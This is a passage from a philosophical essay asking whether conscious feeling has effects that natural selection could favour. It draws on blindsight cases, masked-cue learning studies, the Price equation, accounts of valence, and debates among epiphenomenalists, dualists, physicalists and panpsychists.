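They accept that their masks may have been so strong that the brain did not process the symbols at all, in which case the experiment tested weak signals and not awareness. They answer that similar masks have let people form simpler associations, such as links between words. Other evidence suggests that people can use unseen information in more demanding ways. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (2026), a preregistered study run at several sites, reports that people could keep in mind information they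 were not conscious of, although they did better the more sensitive they were to it. So it seems that some information gets past a mask, but usually not enough for people to choose an action that has to be learned.

### Helen and the patients who guess

Blindsight comes from brain damage, so experimenters don't have to keep the picture faint or brief. In the 1960s the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz removed almost all of a rhesus monkey's primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The monkey, Helen, at first behaved as if she were blind. Nicholas Humphrey, a researcher in the laboratory, spent years playing with her, encouraging her to reach for things and taking her for walks outdoors. She gradually learned to move around obstacles and pick up small pieces of food from the floor. But she never recovered the ability to recognise things by sight,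 and Humphrey concluded that she could see only where they were.

Helen could not report whether she had visual experiences, but human patients can. In the 1970s Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied a man known as D.B., who had lost most of the primary visual cortex on the right side of his brain in an operation. He said he saw nothing over most of the left half of his visual field. When persuaded to guess, he could point to lights there and tell vertical lines from horizontal ones far more often than chance, and he was surprised to learn how well he had done. Another man, T.N., had lost the primary visual cortex on both sides through strokes. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and her colleagues reported that he could walk down a cluttered corridor without his stick and avoid every obstacle, although he did not know he was avoiding anything.

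Some patients can use sight to guide their movements while denying that they see. But they usually do much less with this ability than with ordinary sight. The philosopher Ned Block observes that a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of the visual field. The patient has to be prompted to guess, and often has to be given a choice of answers. We should expect this if feeling is what leads us to act on what we see.

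Lack of practice may also explain some of this. D.B. still had normal vision on his right and could turn his eyes to look at anything that mattered, so he had little reason to learn to use his blind side. Helen had nothing else to rely on, and after years of practice she reached for food without prompting. If she had no visual experience, she seems to have learned from rewards to act on cues she was not aware of. The students shown masked symbols could not do this, but they had only 70 trials, compared with her thousands of hours.

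Helen and the patients may still have had some conscious vision. Some patients say they have a vague sense that something has moved or appeared, though they would not call it seeing. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. A patient with a faint and unfamiliar impression may cautiously answer "no" to the question "Did you see anything?" When the same patient must choose between a vertical and a horizontal line, caution makes no difference, and the faint impression is enough to get the answer right. Morten Overgaard and his colleagues found some support for this in a patient who seemed to have blindsight when she could answer only yes or no. When they offered her a scale of clarity with several levels, her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported.

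Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side but could still reach accurately for lights in the affected part of the visual field. When the monkeys were given a separate response for "no light", they used it for those same lights, which suggests that the lights did not look like lights to them. Phillips could reply that a faint impression might look more like a blank screen than like the bright lights the monkeys saw on their good side. Both interpretations fit the results, so blindsight is less certain evidence of behaviour without experience than it first appears.

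### The outcomes were visible

The people in the masked-cue experiments always saw whether they had won or lost. As in the experiments on learned fear, they were unaware only of the cue, so the results can't show whether the feeling of an outcome teaches anything. But their failure to learn suggests that feeling an outcome is not enough for learning without awareness of what led to it.

In one experiment, the team also recorded people's heartbeats as they won and lost tokens (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2022, *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*). The heart usually slows for a beat or two after bad news about one's performance. When people had seen the symbol, the gap between heartbeats just after the result was about 23 milliseconds longer for losses than for wins. When they had not seen it, the difference was about 1 millisecond, even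 though the loss was just as visible.

A loss alone did not affect the heart, so the reaction seems to depend on how the outcome compares with what the person expected, as the prediction error does. This is evidence against the view that people learn automatically from unpleasant outcomes. But the tokens only bought entries in a prize draw, so losing one may have been too trivial to feel bad, and a painful shock might have affected the heart whether or not people had seen the cue.

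A direct test of the feedback account would have to leave the cue visible and remove the feeling of the outcome. Some studies come close. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes one in which former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. In another, people squeezed a handle for money and gripped harder when an image they could not consciously see showed a larger sum.

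The morphine study is the more important of these because the reward was unfelt. If the reports were accurate, an outcome can keep someone working without being pleasant. But the participants had instructions for the task, so the study shows that an unfelt reward can sustain an action, not that it can teach a new one. Nobody knows whether people would learn which lever delivered the drug from unfelt doses alone. People who reported feeling nothing may also have felt something but not been sure enough to say so, a possibility Phillips raises about blindsight. A version with two unmarked levers, only one of which delivered the drug, and a graded scale for reporting any effect would test the feedback account far better than another experiment with masked symbols.

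### Taking away access and feeling together

Even if such an experiment found that people learned nothing from rewards they did not feel, this would not show that feeling causes the learning, because someone who cannot feel a reward also cannot report it, think about it or connect it with other things they know. Masking a symbol likewise removes both the experience of seeing it and access to the information that it was there, so either loss could explain why people stop choosing correctly.

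Skora and colleagues explain their results mainly by access. They suggest that choosing an action requires distant parts of the brain to exchange information about the symbol, its value and the possible responses, and that the activity a masked symbol produces is too brief and too localized for this exchange. This explanation is plausible, and it would apply equally to a creature whose brain exchanged the information without any feeling.

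To separate access from experience, experimenters would need people who had access to visual information without experiencing it. Block imagines such a patient, a "superblindsighter", who has learned to prompt their own guesses, so that the knowledge that there is a glass of water on the left simply comes to mind. This person would reach for the water when thirsty and could say why, but would insist that they saw nothing. If real people like this learned from unseen cues as well as anyone else, that would be good evidence that access is enough for this kind of learning and that visual experience adds nothing to it. Block does not claim that such patients exist, and Helen, who might have been one, could not describe her experience.

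The alternative is to look for feeling without access. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only four or five. When a tone just after the flash indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Block takes this as a sign that people experience more than they can access at once. Critics reply that people may experience only a general impression of letters, while the details stay unconscious until the tone directs attention to them.

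More data of the same kind would not easily settle this disagreement. We know what people experienced mainly from what they tell us, and they can tell us only about what they have access to. If someone reports nothing, we can't tell whether they had no experience or had one they couldn't report. Experimenters can track people's eyes or pupils instead of asking them, but they first have to learn which signals go with which experiences from people who can report them.

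## Whether selection can act on feeling apart from behaviour

Experimenters can ask people what they felt, but natural selection depends only on how many offspring each creature leaves. Critics of the feedback account base an objection on this.

1. Selection favours a trait only if the trait affects how many offspring its bearers leave.
2. A trait can do that only by changing what its bearers do or how their bodies work.
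3. A zombie does everything its conscious twin does, and its body works in the same way.
4. So the zombie would leave just as many offspring.
5. So feeling adds nothing that selection could favour.

In *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker* (2000), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad challenges adaptationists to name an advantage of doing something consciously, describe the mechanism behind it, and explain how an animal would lose the advantage if the same mechanism worked unconsciously. For example, an animal that detected an injury to its leg, rested the leg and learned to avoid the cause would benefit just as much if it felt no pain. Harnad applies the same test to attention, fear, memory and inference, and concludes that consciousness cannot be an adaptation.

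He doesn't doubt that we are conscious. He suspects that people resist his conclusion because of their sense of free will. We are convinced that we act because we choose to, so we expect conscious choice to have some use. On his view, though, the brain causes our actions and consciousness accompanies its activity. Our sense of free will might explain why the feedback account is attractive, but it has no bearing on whether the account is true.

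Bernardo Kastrup reaches a similar conclusion from physics in IAI's *Consciousness Cannot Have Evolved*. Physics describes particles by quantities such as mass and charge, and on a materialist view these quantities account for every effect. How red looks is not a quantity, so Kastrup infers that, if materialism is true, an animal would survive equally well with or without experience. The inference assumes that a quality can't be the thing the quantities describe. If the quantities do describe experience, as a number on a map describes a hill's height, then experience could still affect behaviour.

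Step 3 of the objection is true by definition, because philosophers define zombies that way. The definition doesn't establish whether any animal could be a zombie, or whether selection ever had both zombies and conscious animals to act on.

### Two traits that spread together

Biologists have a formula for how selection changes a trait. The geneticist George Price published it in 1970, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in this form:

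change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ mean *w* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ mean *w*

Here *w* is an individual's fitness, meaning its number of offspring, and *z* is its value for the trait. If *z* is 1 for animals that have the trait and 0 for those that lack it, the average of *z* is the trait's frequency. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures how much fitness and the trait vary together, and equals the average of *w* × *z* minus the average of *w* times the average of *z*. The formula's second term covers everything else, such as mutations that make offspring differ from their parents. When offspring inherit the trait exactly, this term is zero, leaving only the covariance.

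Suppose that 40 per cent of a population have a control circuit that makes them avoid whatever has injured them, and that these animals also feel pain. They leave an average of 1.2 offspring each. The other 60 per cent have neither the circuit nor the feeling, and leave an average of 1.0. Mean fitness is then 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.08. The covariance between fitness and having the circuit is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 1.08 = 0.048. Dividing this by mean fitness gives 0.044, so the circuit rises from 40 to 44.4 per cent of the population in one generation.

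The feeling goes with high fitness just as the circuit does, because the same animals have both. The calculation would be identical whether the circuit alone raised fitness, the feeling alone did, or the animals needed the two together. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) stresses that this part of the formula is not a causal claim. A trait may go with high fitness because the trait raises fitness, because high fitness causes the trait, or because something else causes both.

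Feeling would spread with a useful circuit even if the feeling itself had no effect, so the objection is wrong if it means that feeling had to do something to spread. But feeling would then be a by-product, and the feedback account requires it to affect behaviour.

### Pumping and thumping

In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. He imagines a population in which some animals have hearts and others don't. The hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If hearts spread, pumping and thumping become more common together, so there is selection *of* both. There is selection *for* a trait only if having it causes greater reproductive success, and only pumping does so. In these terms, pumping is an adaptation and thumping is a by-product.

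He illustrates this with a toy that contains balls of three sizes, in which every large ball is red, every medium one yellow and every small one green. Inside are discs with holes that get smaller from each disc to the next one down. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls reach the bottom because they are small. Their colour has no effect on where they end up, even though colour and size go together perfectly.

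Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that when two traits always occur together, there can be no selection for one and not the other, since natural selection has no mind that could tell them apart. Sober replies that it doesn't need one. Whether a heart's pumping or its noise helps an animal survive is a fact about hearts, which biologists could discover by removing one effect while keeping the other. Likewise, when two genes always occur together in the wild, geneticists can disable each separately and see which loss harms the animals.

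This reply helps both sides of the argument about feeling. Pain might be what makes a circuit useful although the two always occur together, but that pairing doesn't show that pain has any effect. Animals with the circuit but no feeling would help settle the question. Suppose that 40 per cent of a population have both, 30 per cent have only the circuit and 30 per cent have neither. The table shows one generation of selection under two assumptions about the animals with only the circuit.

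| Offspring of animals with only the circuit | Animals with the circuit | Animals with feeling | Share of circuit-bearers that feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, the same as animals with both | 70% → 73.7% | 40% → 42.1% | 57.1% → 57.1% |
| 1.0, the same as animals with neither | 70% → 72.2% | 40% → 44.4% | 57.1% → 61.5% |

Feeling becomes more common whether or not the circuit depends on it, so its spread alone doesn't show that there is selection for feeling. The last column distinguishes the two cases by giving the proportion of circuit-bearers that feel. That proportion stays the same if the circuit works equally well without feeling, but rises if the circuit depends on feeling, in which case there is selection for feeling.

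Nobody knows how to find or make an animal of the middle kind. People with blindsight come closest, but they have lost part of the brain as well as some of their visual experience. The zombie objection assumes that the first row is true, which nobody has observed.

### Variants that development can produce

Selection can act only on differences among animals that exist, and mutation and development limit which animals can exist. If a certain kind of brain activity always comes with pain, no animal has ever had that activity without pain, even if philosophers can imagine one. David Chalmers, who did most to make such imagined "zombies" famous, thinks they probably could not occur under the actual laws of nature. If so, selection never had a chance to favour a conscious animal over its zombie twin, just as it never had a chance to favour a thumping heart over a silent one that was otherwise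 the same.

This answers anyone who thinks the mere possibility of zombies makes the evolution of feeling mysterious, but it doesn't make feeling an adaptation. Thumping also comes with every working heart, and it was not selected for.

A rival much more likely to have existed is an animal that avoided injury as well as the others did but used a differently built circuit and felt nothing. Harnad would say that the difference does not affect selection. He points out that there are several ways to detect light, including the eyes of horseshoe crabs and the retinas of mammals. But retinas are still adaptations for seeing. Suppose that 20 per cent of a population avoid injury with a felt circuit, 20 per cent avoid it equally well with an unfelt one, and the rest have neither. With the same fitnesses as before, each circuit rises to 22.2 per cent. The two circuits stay equally common, while animals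 with neither become rarer. If pain is what makes the felt circuit work, selection favours pain in the animals that have it, even though other animals manage without. Which circuit a species ended up with might depend on which mutation happened first.

Harnad's challenge is harder to meet because it requires exactly the same mechanism without the feeling. But this wording already assumes that the feeling is not part of the mechanism. It is like asking what advantage an animal would lose if exactly the same mechanism moved its blood without the heart pumping. The question makes no sense, because pumping is how the mechanism works. If feeling pain just is the control process at work, the feeling cannot be removed while the mechanism stays the same, and the 40 per cent calculation counted one trait twice under two names.

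Even if the pain and the circuit's activity are the same event, that doesn't by itself show that selection can act on the painfulness. A heartbeat both pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping matters to survival. Someone who makes this reply must also claim that the painfulness itself, rather than some other feature of the activity, drives the avoidance. Whether that claim is plausible depends on how feelings are related to the brain.

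### When feeling follows the brain only loosely

Feeling may not always accompany a particular circuit. Williams (2025), in *Qualia & Natural Selection*, calculates how far selection on physical structure could shape feelings if the link between them were imperfect. The key quantity is the fidelity of the link, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the square root of the share of variation in feeling that differences in structure account for. In the population with three kinds of animal, four in seven of those with the circuit feel pain, and the fidelity is about 0.53.

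Williams shows that the correlation between feeling and fitness can't exceed the fidelity if fitness is connected with feeling only through structure. So the looser the link between structure and feeling, the less selection on brains affects what animals feel. In the first row of the table, for example, the circuit alone determines fitness, so its correlation with fitness is 1, while feeling's correlation with fitness is 0.53.

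Poor inheritance can cancel the effect altogether. Take 1,000 animals from the first population. The 400 that have both the circuit and the feeling leave 480 offspring, and the other 600 leave 600. Suppose one in ten of the 480 inherits the circuit without the feeling. The circuit still reaches 480 of the 1,080 offspring, or 44.4 per cent, but only 432 feel pain, which is 40 per cent, the same share as in the parents' generation. Williams uses the term "qualitative selection limit" for the point at which such losses overwhelm the effect of selection.

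If feelings had no link to the brain, they would drift at random while the brain's circuits went on improving. So anyone who thinks evolution gave us orderly feelings must assume that feelings follow the brain fairly closely. By-product accounts can meet this condition as easily as the feedback account, since Williams's argument doesn't require feelings to do anything.

Williams also derives a stricter limit, the fidelity multiplied by the correlation between structure and fitness. This seems to fail for some of the most common feelings. Suppose a third of animals have a body temperature of 35 °C, a third 37 °C and a third 39 °C, and that those at 37 °C feel comfortable and leave the most offspring, while the other two groups do equally badly. Comfort then correlates perfectly with fitness, but temperature has no overall correlation with it, because being too cold is as bad as being too hot.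 The stricter limit would put the correlation between comfort and fitness at zero, so it can't be right in general, although it holds when feeling rises or falls steadily with the physical quantity. This example doesn't affect the simpler limit.

### Would a function for feeling rule out zombies?

*Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* uses zombies to press the question of what consciousness is for. Fitch and colleagues reverse the argument. They say that if feeling has a function that nothing else performs, a creature without feeling could not perform it and would not behave as we do. Suppose that learning to avoid the place where an injury happened requires the painfulness of pain. A creature without it might still pull its hand from the stove and shout, but it would go back to the stove the next day, and an observer could see the difference. The "zombic hunch", the intuition that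 zombies are possible, would then be false.

The reasoning is valid, but it can be used to argue either that zombies are impossible because feeling has a function of its own, or that feeling has no function of its own because zombies are possible. Each argument needs separate evidence for its premise.

Fitch and colleagues admit that asking about the functions of feeling could be seen as begging the question, because the zombie thought experiment is meant to show that feeling is conceptually independent of behaviour and the nervous system. They answer that accepting the zombie argument means giving up too soon. People once thought that life required a special vital force, the *élan vital*, but biologists later explained life as a set of physical processes. Fitch and colleagues are willing to bet that consciousness will be explained in the same way.

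The admission seems more damaging than they allow. They mention that disturbances of consciousness such as schizophrenia and dementia disrupt behaviour. But those conditions also disrupt the brain, as does an inborn inability to feel pain, so a defender of zombies can attribute the change in behaviour to the brain. Such observations fit the view that feeling has a function, but they don't rule out the view that the brain activity would have been enough without feeling.

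The comparison with life also assumes part of what is in dispute. Growth, reproduction and metabolism are things organisms do, so explaining how organisms do them left nothing for a vital force to explain. Feeling may not be something organisms do in this sense. If it isn't, we could explain all their behaviour and still not know why any of it comes with feeling. The bet may well be good, but it is a prediction about science and gives no present reason to think that feeling has a function.

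In *Pondering “consciousness”*, whose main text he wrote with ChatGPT, Harnad criticises the collection of papers that Fitch and colleagues introduced. He complains that nearly every chapter describes something animals can do and then assumes that they feel something while doing it. Andrews and Miller, for example, propose that feeling evolved to support social coordination. Crystal argues that rats remember what happened, where and when, and infers that they must feel something like reliving the past. Harnad objects that an unfelt process might coordinate the group or replay the memory equally well.

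The piece also says it is "surely true" that feeling plays adaptive roles in learning and decision-making, which is hard to reconcile with Harnad's argument of 2000. If feeling helps animals to learn, taking it away would put them at a disadvantage. The remaining complaint is that nobody has explained how and why a brain process comes to be felt, which is a separate question from whether feeling has effects. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone knew how it worked, and we could similarly have good evidence that feeling changes behaviour before we understood where feeling comes from. The criticism is still fair to many of the chapters, because they give little evidence that feeling has effects of its own.

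### Blue feathers

Whether feeling is an adaptation also depends on what counts as one trait. Most biologists treat an eye as a single trait, though it has a lens, a retina and a colour. Mikhalevich distinguishes three ways of dividing an organism into traits. The first uses observable features, and she sets this method aside as arbitrary. The second lets the division vary with the purposes of the research. The third, which she adopts for the sake of argument, treats features as parts of one trait if selection favoured them for the same function.

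She asks us to suppose that all feathers were blue because of some quirk of development. The blueness would not be part of the wing as an adaptation for flight, because a bird with feathers of another colour would fly just as well. Hollowness would be part of it, since hollow feathers are lighter. Similarly, even if every pleasant or unpleasant state on Earth were felt, feeling would be an adaptation only if it helped valence perform its function.

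This test is easy to apply to feathers, because anyone can dye one. It would be harder if the microscopic structure that made a feather blue also made it stiff. Removing the blue would then ruin the feather, and someone might wrongly conclude that birds need blue feathers to fly. Inferring from pain asymbolia that unpleasantness makes people protect themselves carries the same risk.

Mikhalevich then returns to the two views of valence. On the hedonic account, valence is a quality of experience, so its relation to feeling is constitutive, meaning that one is part of what the other is. This isn't enough to establish the feedback account, though it seems to support it. As in the feathers example, a feature can always be present and still do nothing.

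If valence is a representation of value, as Carruthers thinks, the relation is causal, and it could take several forms.

| How valence and feeling might be related | What this would mean for feeling |
|---|---|
| One mechanism produces both | A by-product, unless feeling also has useful effects |
| Valence produces feeling | A by-product |
| Feeling produces valence | An adaptation, because valence depends on it |
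| Each contributes separately to something useful, such as complex decisions | An adaptation, if selection favoured both for that contribution |
| Both belong to a system with many causal links | Could be either |

Mikhalevich finds it hard to see how feeling could produce a representation of value, or how such a representation could produce feeling, which counts against the second and third rows. Defenders of adaptation are left mostly with the last two rows, and they need to describe the mechanism by which feeling contributes.

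Feeling might also have begun as a by-product of valence and later become useful in making complicated decisions, which would make it an exaptation. But feeling would need to have effects by the time it became useful, so an epiphenomenalist can't accept this explanation.

Mikhalevich does not regard a by-product explanation as a failure. She cites the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who argued that such explanations are demanding because they have to describe both what selection favoured and how development tied the by-product to it. They may be less useful, though, for predicting where else consciousness occurs. If feeling evolved to solve a particular problem, we could look for it in other animals that faced the same problem, but we would have less to guide us if it were a by-product of development.

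### Can there be unfelt pleasure?

If the representational account is right, selection can favour pleasure and displeasure without feeling. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, finds this account more plausible than the hedonic one. The representation he has in mind is a graded signal rather than a thought such as "this is good for me". It is more like the impression that one crowd is larger than another, which people can have without counting.

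On a third account, valence is a sort of command. In Birch's version, a pleasant experience is in effect a command to the animal to get more of that experience, and an unpleasant one is a command to get less. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, argues that valence is a representation of value and not a command. According to Mikhalevich, one of Carruthers's reasons is that valence kept its role in decisions and learning because it carried reliable information about what was good for the animal. Commands would therefore have to carry this information too, and an account that needs only the information is simpler. Mikhalevich replies that the simpler account need not be true, especially about minds.

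Carruthers's *On Valence* describes valence as the common currency of intuitive decisions in people and animals. Cabanac gave this role to felt pleasure, but on Carruthers's view valence need not be felt.

*Pleasure and Desire*, a short essay that draws on Carruthers's work, cites signals that the gut sends to deep parts of the brain when it detects sugar or fat. These signals act as rewards although people don't feel them, and the essay counts them as unconscious pleasure. Someone who holds the hedonic account could reply that an unfelt signal isn't pleasure. But the signal would presumably still influence what people eat, so some of the effects on behaviour that the feedback account attributes to feeling seem to occur without it.

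Everyday moods are less clear evidence. People can be irritable without realising it, and their irritability can affect their judgement. But as Mikhalevich points out, someone who fails to notice a feeling may still have it. She also warns that although unfelt signals can represent value in a computer program or a bacterium, it doesn't follow that they could motivate an animal with a complex life. Mahr and Fischer, whom she cites, speculate that feeling might let an animal learn the value of things in a way that merely representing them could not. If they are right, feeling has the function that the feedback account needs.

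The hedonic account has its own difficulty with slugs and snails. These animals have a circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive, triggers approach or withdrawal, and strengthens the memory of the event. If this is valence, and valence is always felt, then slugs and snails have feelings. Some biologists suspect that the circuit has too few neurons for that. A defender of the hedonic account can reply that the circuit lacks true valence, but then we can no longer tell whether an animal has valence from what it approaches and avoids.

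### What the Cambrian can tell us

Even if feeling has an evolutionary function, we might not be able to discover it by thinking about evolution. Christian de Weerd and Leonard Dung argue in *How to Live in the Moment* that evolutionary reasoning doesn't give independent evidence strong enough to be a foundation for the science of consciousness. They don't object to using it to come up with hypotheses, only to using it to justify them.

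De Weerd and Dung's main example is Veit's theory that animals in the Cambrian had to choose among many more actions and needed a common scale of value to do it. They reply, as Mikhalevich does, that even if this is right, it shows at most that valence has a function, not that feeling it does. Veit accepts that an unfelt scale was possible but claims that a felt one was more efficient and probably easier to evolve. De Weerd and Dung answer that he has given no evidence for this, and that any evidence would have to come from a theory of consciousness, not from facts about the Cambrian.

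Veit also says that animals with rich senses but almost no ability to evaluate would count against his theory, because on his view conscious perception grew out of feelings of good and bad. But such animals would be no problem for him if they had no conscious experience, so we would first need to know whether they were conscious. The same difficulty affects his account of an earlier burst of evolution, in the Avalon period about 575 million years ago. Some animals of that time had complex senses and movements and still died out, and Veit suggests that they lacked the necessary evaluative system. Even if they did, we can't learn from their fossils whether the later animals that had one felt anything.

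One problem is that plausible stories are easy to produce. Humphrey's idea that feeling helps animals to understand one another also describes something useful, but it would make self-awareness fundamental, whereas Veit thinks simple pleasure and displeasure came first. Fossil skulls and ancient tools can't settle the matter unless we already know which kinds of brain or skill go with consciousness. The reasoning could also become circular if someone used a theory of consciousness to work out when consciousness first appeared, and then cited that date in support of the theory.

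De Weerd and Dung think evolutionary reasoning is useful once we have evidence from living animals. If two species are conscious and their common ancestor was not, consciousness must have evolved separately in each lineage. If it also does the same thing in both, that is some evidence that it must do that thing wherever it occurs. If arthropods such as crabs and insects turn out to be conscious, biologists should look next at their close relatives, the velvet worms. Since some Cambrian arthropods had brains much like those of modern ones, consciousness in modern arthropods would also suggest that consciousness evolved more than 500 million years ago.

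This seems right about dates and about which animals are conscious, but the evidence from living animals is less secure than de Weerd and Dung's contrast suggests. For instance, they mention that researchers could look for a brain mechanism that helps with difficult trade-offs and responds differently to seen and unseen stimuli. Finding one would link the mechanism to what people can report, and so to access, but it might not tell us whether feeling adds anything.

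Their criticism largely doesn't apply to James's argument from the match between feelings and survival, because that argument starts from something we can observe now and uses natural selection only to explain it. James also wanted to know why burns feel bad instead of good. Comparing a zombie with its conscious twin doesn't address this, because the two differ in whether they feel anything.

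## How feeling would have to be related to the brain

James's question calls for a different comparison, between an ordinary person and one whose pains and pleasures are swapped. To the second person, a burn feels thrilling and cold water on the burnt hand feels agonizing. Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought* calls such people "pain-pleasure inverts".

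If the invert's brain otherwise works exactly as ours does, whether the invert would behave differently depends on how feelings are related to the brain. Philosophers have four main views about this. Epiphenomenalists think the brain causes feelings, but feelings cause nothing physical. Interactionist dualists think feelings are not physical but do affect the brain. Physicalists think feelings are brain activity, or that brain activity wholly fixes them. Panpsychists think consciousness is a basic feature of nature that exists far beyond animals, perhaps even in electrons.

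| View | Do feelings affect behaviour? | Would the swap change behaviour? | Does the view explain why burns feel bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | No | No | No |
| Interactionist dualism | Yes | Yes, if pain and pleasure kept their usual effects | Only if we take it for granted that pain causes avoidance |
| Physicalism | Yes | The swap is impossible, since the same brain activity is the same feeling | Only if we take it for granted which brain activity is pain |
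| Panpsychism | Yes, on most versions | Not on the best-known version | Not by itself |

A feeling can affect behaviour even if a quite different feeling could have had the same effect. A red light stops traffic, but a green one would do so equally well if drivers had learned to stop at green. Similarly, pain might make animals withdraw only because of a law of nature, and under a different law pleasure could have had that effect. The feedback account needs feelings to have effects, but to explain James's match it also needs a reason why pain has the effect it does. Without one, the connection looks like luck. Pautz (2020) develops this problem from a remark by David Chalmers in *Consciousness and Coincidence*.

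Epiphenomenalism relies the most on luck to explain why feelings suit behaviour. On that view, the invert snatches the hand away, runs the tap and complains of terrible pain, while enjoying the burn and hating the water. Many people find this absurd, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that reaction may have turned more people against the view than any other argument. Epiphenomenalists reply that it is never obvious what causes what.

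### Popper and Eccles

Karl Popper and the neurophysiologist John Eccles defended interactionism in their 1977 book *The Self and Its Brain*. Eccles suggested that the conscious mind reads, and can alter, the activity of certain groups of cells in the cortex. Popper added his argument that a useless mind could not have evolved.

If feelings guide behaviour, an invert, someone who feels pleasure where others feel pain, should be easy to spot. A burn would feel delightful to them, and because delight makes people seek more of whatever caused it, they would put their hand back on the stove. Natural selection would soon remove such people.

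But this assumes that delight still has its usual effect. For an interactionist, laws of nature determine which brain states cause which feelings and what those feelings do to the brain. If both sets of laws were reversed, burns would cause delight and delight would make people pull away. Robinson and his fellow philosopher Joseph Corabi agree that selection can't explain why we don't live in that world. Selection can change inherited traits, such as which injuries set off which nerves, but it can't change a law of nature.

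The philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett illustrate the point in *Psychophysical Harmony*. They imagine a machine that makes sounds and prints words, such as "LOUD" after a loud noise and "RISING" after a rising tone. We would not understand why the words fit the sounds if we knew only that the sounds influence the printing, because they could have influenced it in countless other ways. For example, high notes might have made the machine print words from near the end of the alphabet.

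Interactionism also has a well-known difficulty with physics. Nerve signals seem to be enough to explain how the hand reaches the tap. If they are, either the pain is a second cause that makes no difference, or it interferes with the physical chain of events. Physiologists have found no such interference.

### If pain is brain activity

Physicalism avoids this difficulty. If pain is a certain kind of nerve activity, it has whatever effects that activity has, and nobody could swap pain and pleasure without changing the brain, just as nobody could remove the H₂O and leave the water.

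Physicalism doesn't explain why pleasure goes with activity that makes animals continue what they are doing, and pain with activity that makes them stop. It implies only that each feeling is some physical state or other, which, as Robinson points out, is compatible with arsenic being delicious. A scientist could know that one kind of brain activity makes animals continue and another makes them stop without yet knowing which is pleasure and which is pain. If the activity that made animals stop had turned out to be pleasure, physicalism would have been no less plausible than it is now.

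One reply is that identities don't need explaining. Nobody asks why Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens. According to Mørch, Robinson's 2007 article answers that the identity of a feeling with brain activity seems unintelligible in a way that other identities don't. Some physicalists agree and say this is because the way we think about feelings gives us no hint of their physical nature. That might explain why the identity seems odd, but it still wouldn't have let anyone predict that the stopping activity would hurt.

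Other physicalists hold that "pain" means whatever state is caused by injury and makes creatures avoid it. An invert is then a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and there is no match between feeling and behaviour to explain. Mørch objects that if this were what we meant by pain, the match would never have puzzled us. Most of us can make sense of a creature that withdraws from things that feel good, however strange it would be. The definition seems to describe what pain does but not how it feels.

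### Corabi and Robinson

Corabi concludes in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument* (2014) that defenders of James's argument have misunderstood what it could prove. They usually take it to count against epiphenomenalism and in favour of any view on which feelings have effects. But interactionists also have to choose among many possible laws, so if the argument worked, it would count against every form of dualism. Physicalism would escape only if every detailed version paired feelings with brain activity as we actually find them paired. Corabi thinks this is almost certainly false, because physicalists have to choose among possible identities just as dualists choose among laws.

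Suppose someone thinks that epiphenomenalism and physicalism are equally likely, and that each has two equally likely versions, one on which injury feels bad and one on which it feels good. Each of the four versions then has a probability of one quarter. Discovering that injury feels bad eliminates one version of each theory. The two that remain are still equally likely, so the discovery gives no reason to prefer either theory. The match earlier reduced confidence in epiphenomenalism from one half to one third because we assumed that the match was bound to arise if feelings have effects, an assumption Corabi rejects.

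Some of James's argument may survive. Suppose an interactionist believes that a single law gives pain and pleasure opposite effects. If pain causes avoidance, selection will attach it to all the harmful conditions among the ten that matter for survival, since animals that enjoyed any of them would die out. The match between feelings and survival then depends on one coin toss, which decides whether pain causes avoidance or approach. An epiphenomenalist who needs a separate law for each condition needs ten tosses to come out right. After seeing the match, someone who began undecided between the two views should give epiphenomenalism a probability of only about 1 in 500. But if the epiphenomenalist also needs only one law, the two views are equally probable again. So the effects of feelings could explain why harmful things all feel the same way, but not why they feel bad rather than good.

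Robinson, replying to Corabi in the same issue of the journal, agrees that the match gives physicalism less support than people often suppose, but disagrees about what the evidence is. Corabi wanted to state it in as much detail as possible, for instance that a certain kind of cut leads to a certain kind of feeling, which leads to a certain movement. Robinson objects that this leaves out what James noticed, that the cut is harmful and the feeling unpleasant. Selection wouldn't predict the details anyway, because once a cut hurts enough to make an animal avoid it, there is little further pressure on exactly how much it hurts.

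Robinson concludes that epiphenomenalists must still either explain the match or show that their rivals can't. This seems right, although he is not entirely consistent about the rivals. He says that physicalism together with natural selection predicts that harmful things will mostly be unpleasant, but later says that physicalism may not explain this. Both can be true only if the prediction depends on the assumption that unpleasantness goes with avoidance, which is the point in dispute.

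### Feeling as the inside of matter

Gaudry (2018), in *Liking What's Good for You*, notes that neither Corabi nor Robinson applies his argument to panpsychism. Gaudry prefers the philosophy of Alfred North Whitehead, in which the world consists of momentary experiences that influence one another. In an animal, one dominant series of experiences makes up the self and influences the rest of the body. On this view, feelings can move limbs without acting on the physical world from outside it.

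The best-known version of panpsychism is inspired by Bertrand Russell. Physics describes what particles do, such as attracting and repelling one another, but not what they are in themselves. Russellian panpsychists propose that particles are, in themselves, experience. On this view, feelings have effects without competing with physical causes, because physical causes consist of them. But it is hard to see how the tiny experiences of many particles could add up to one person's headache.

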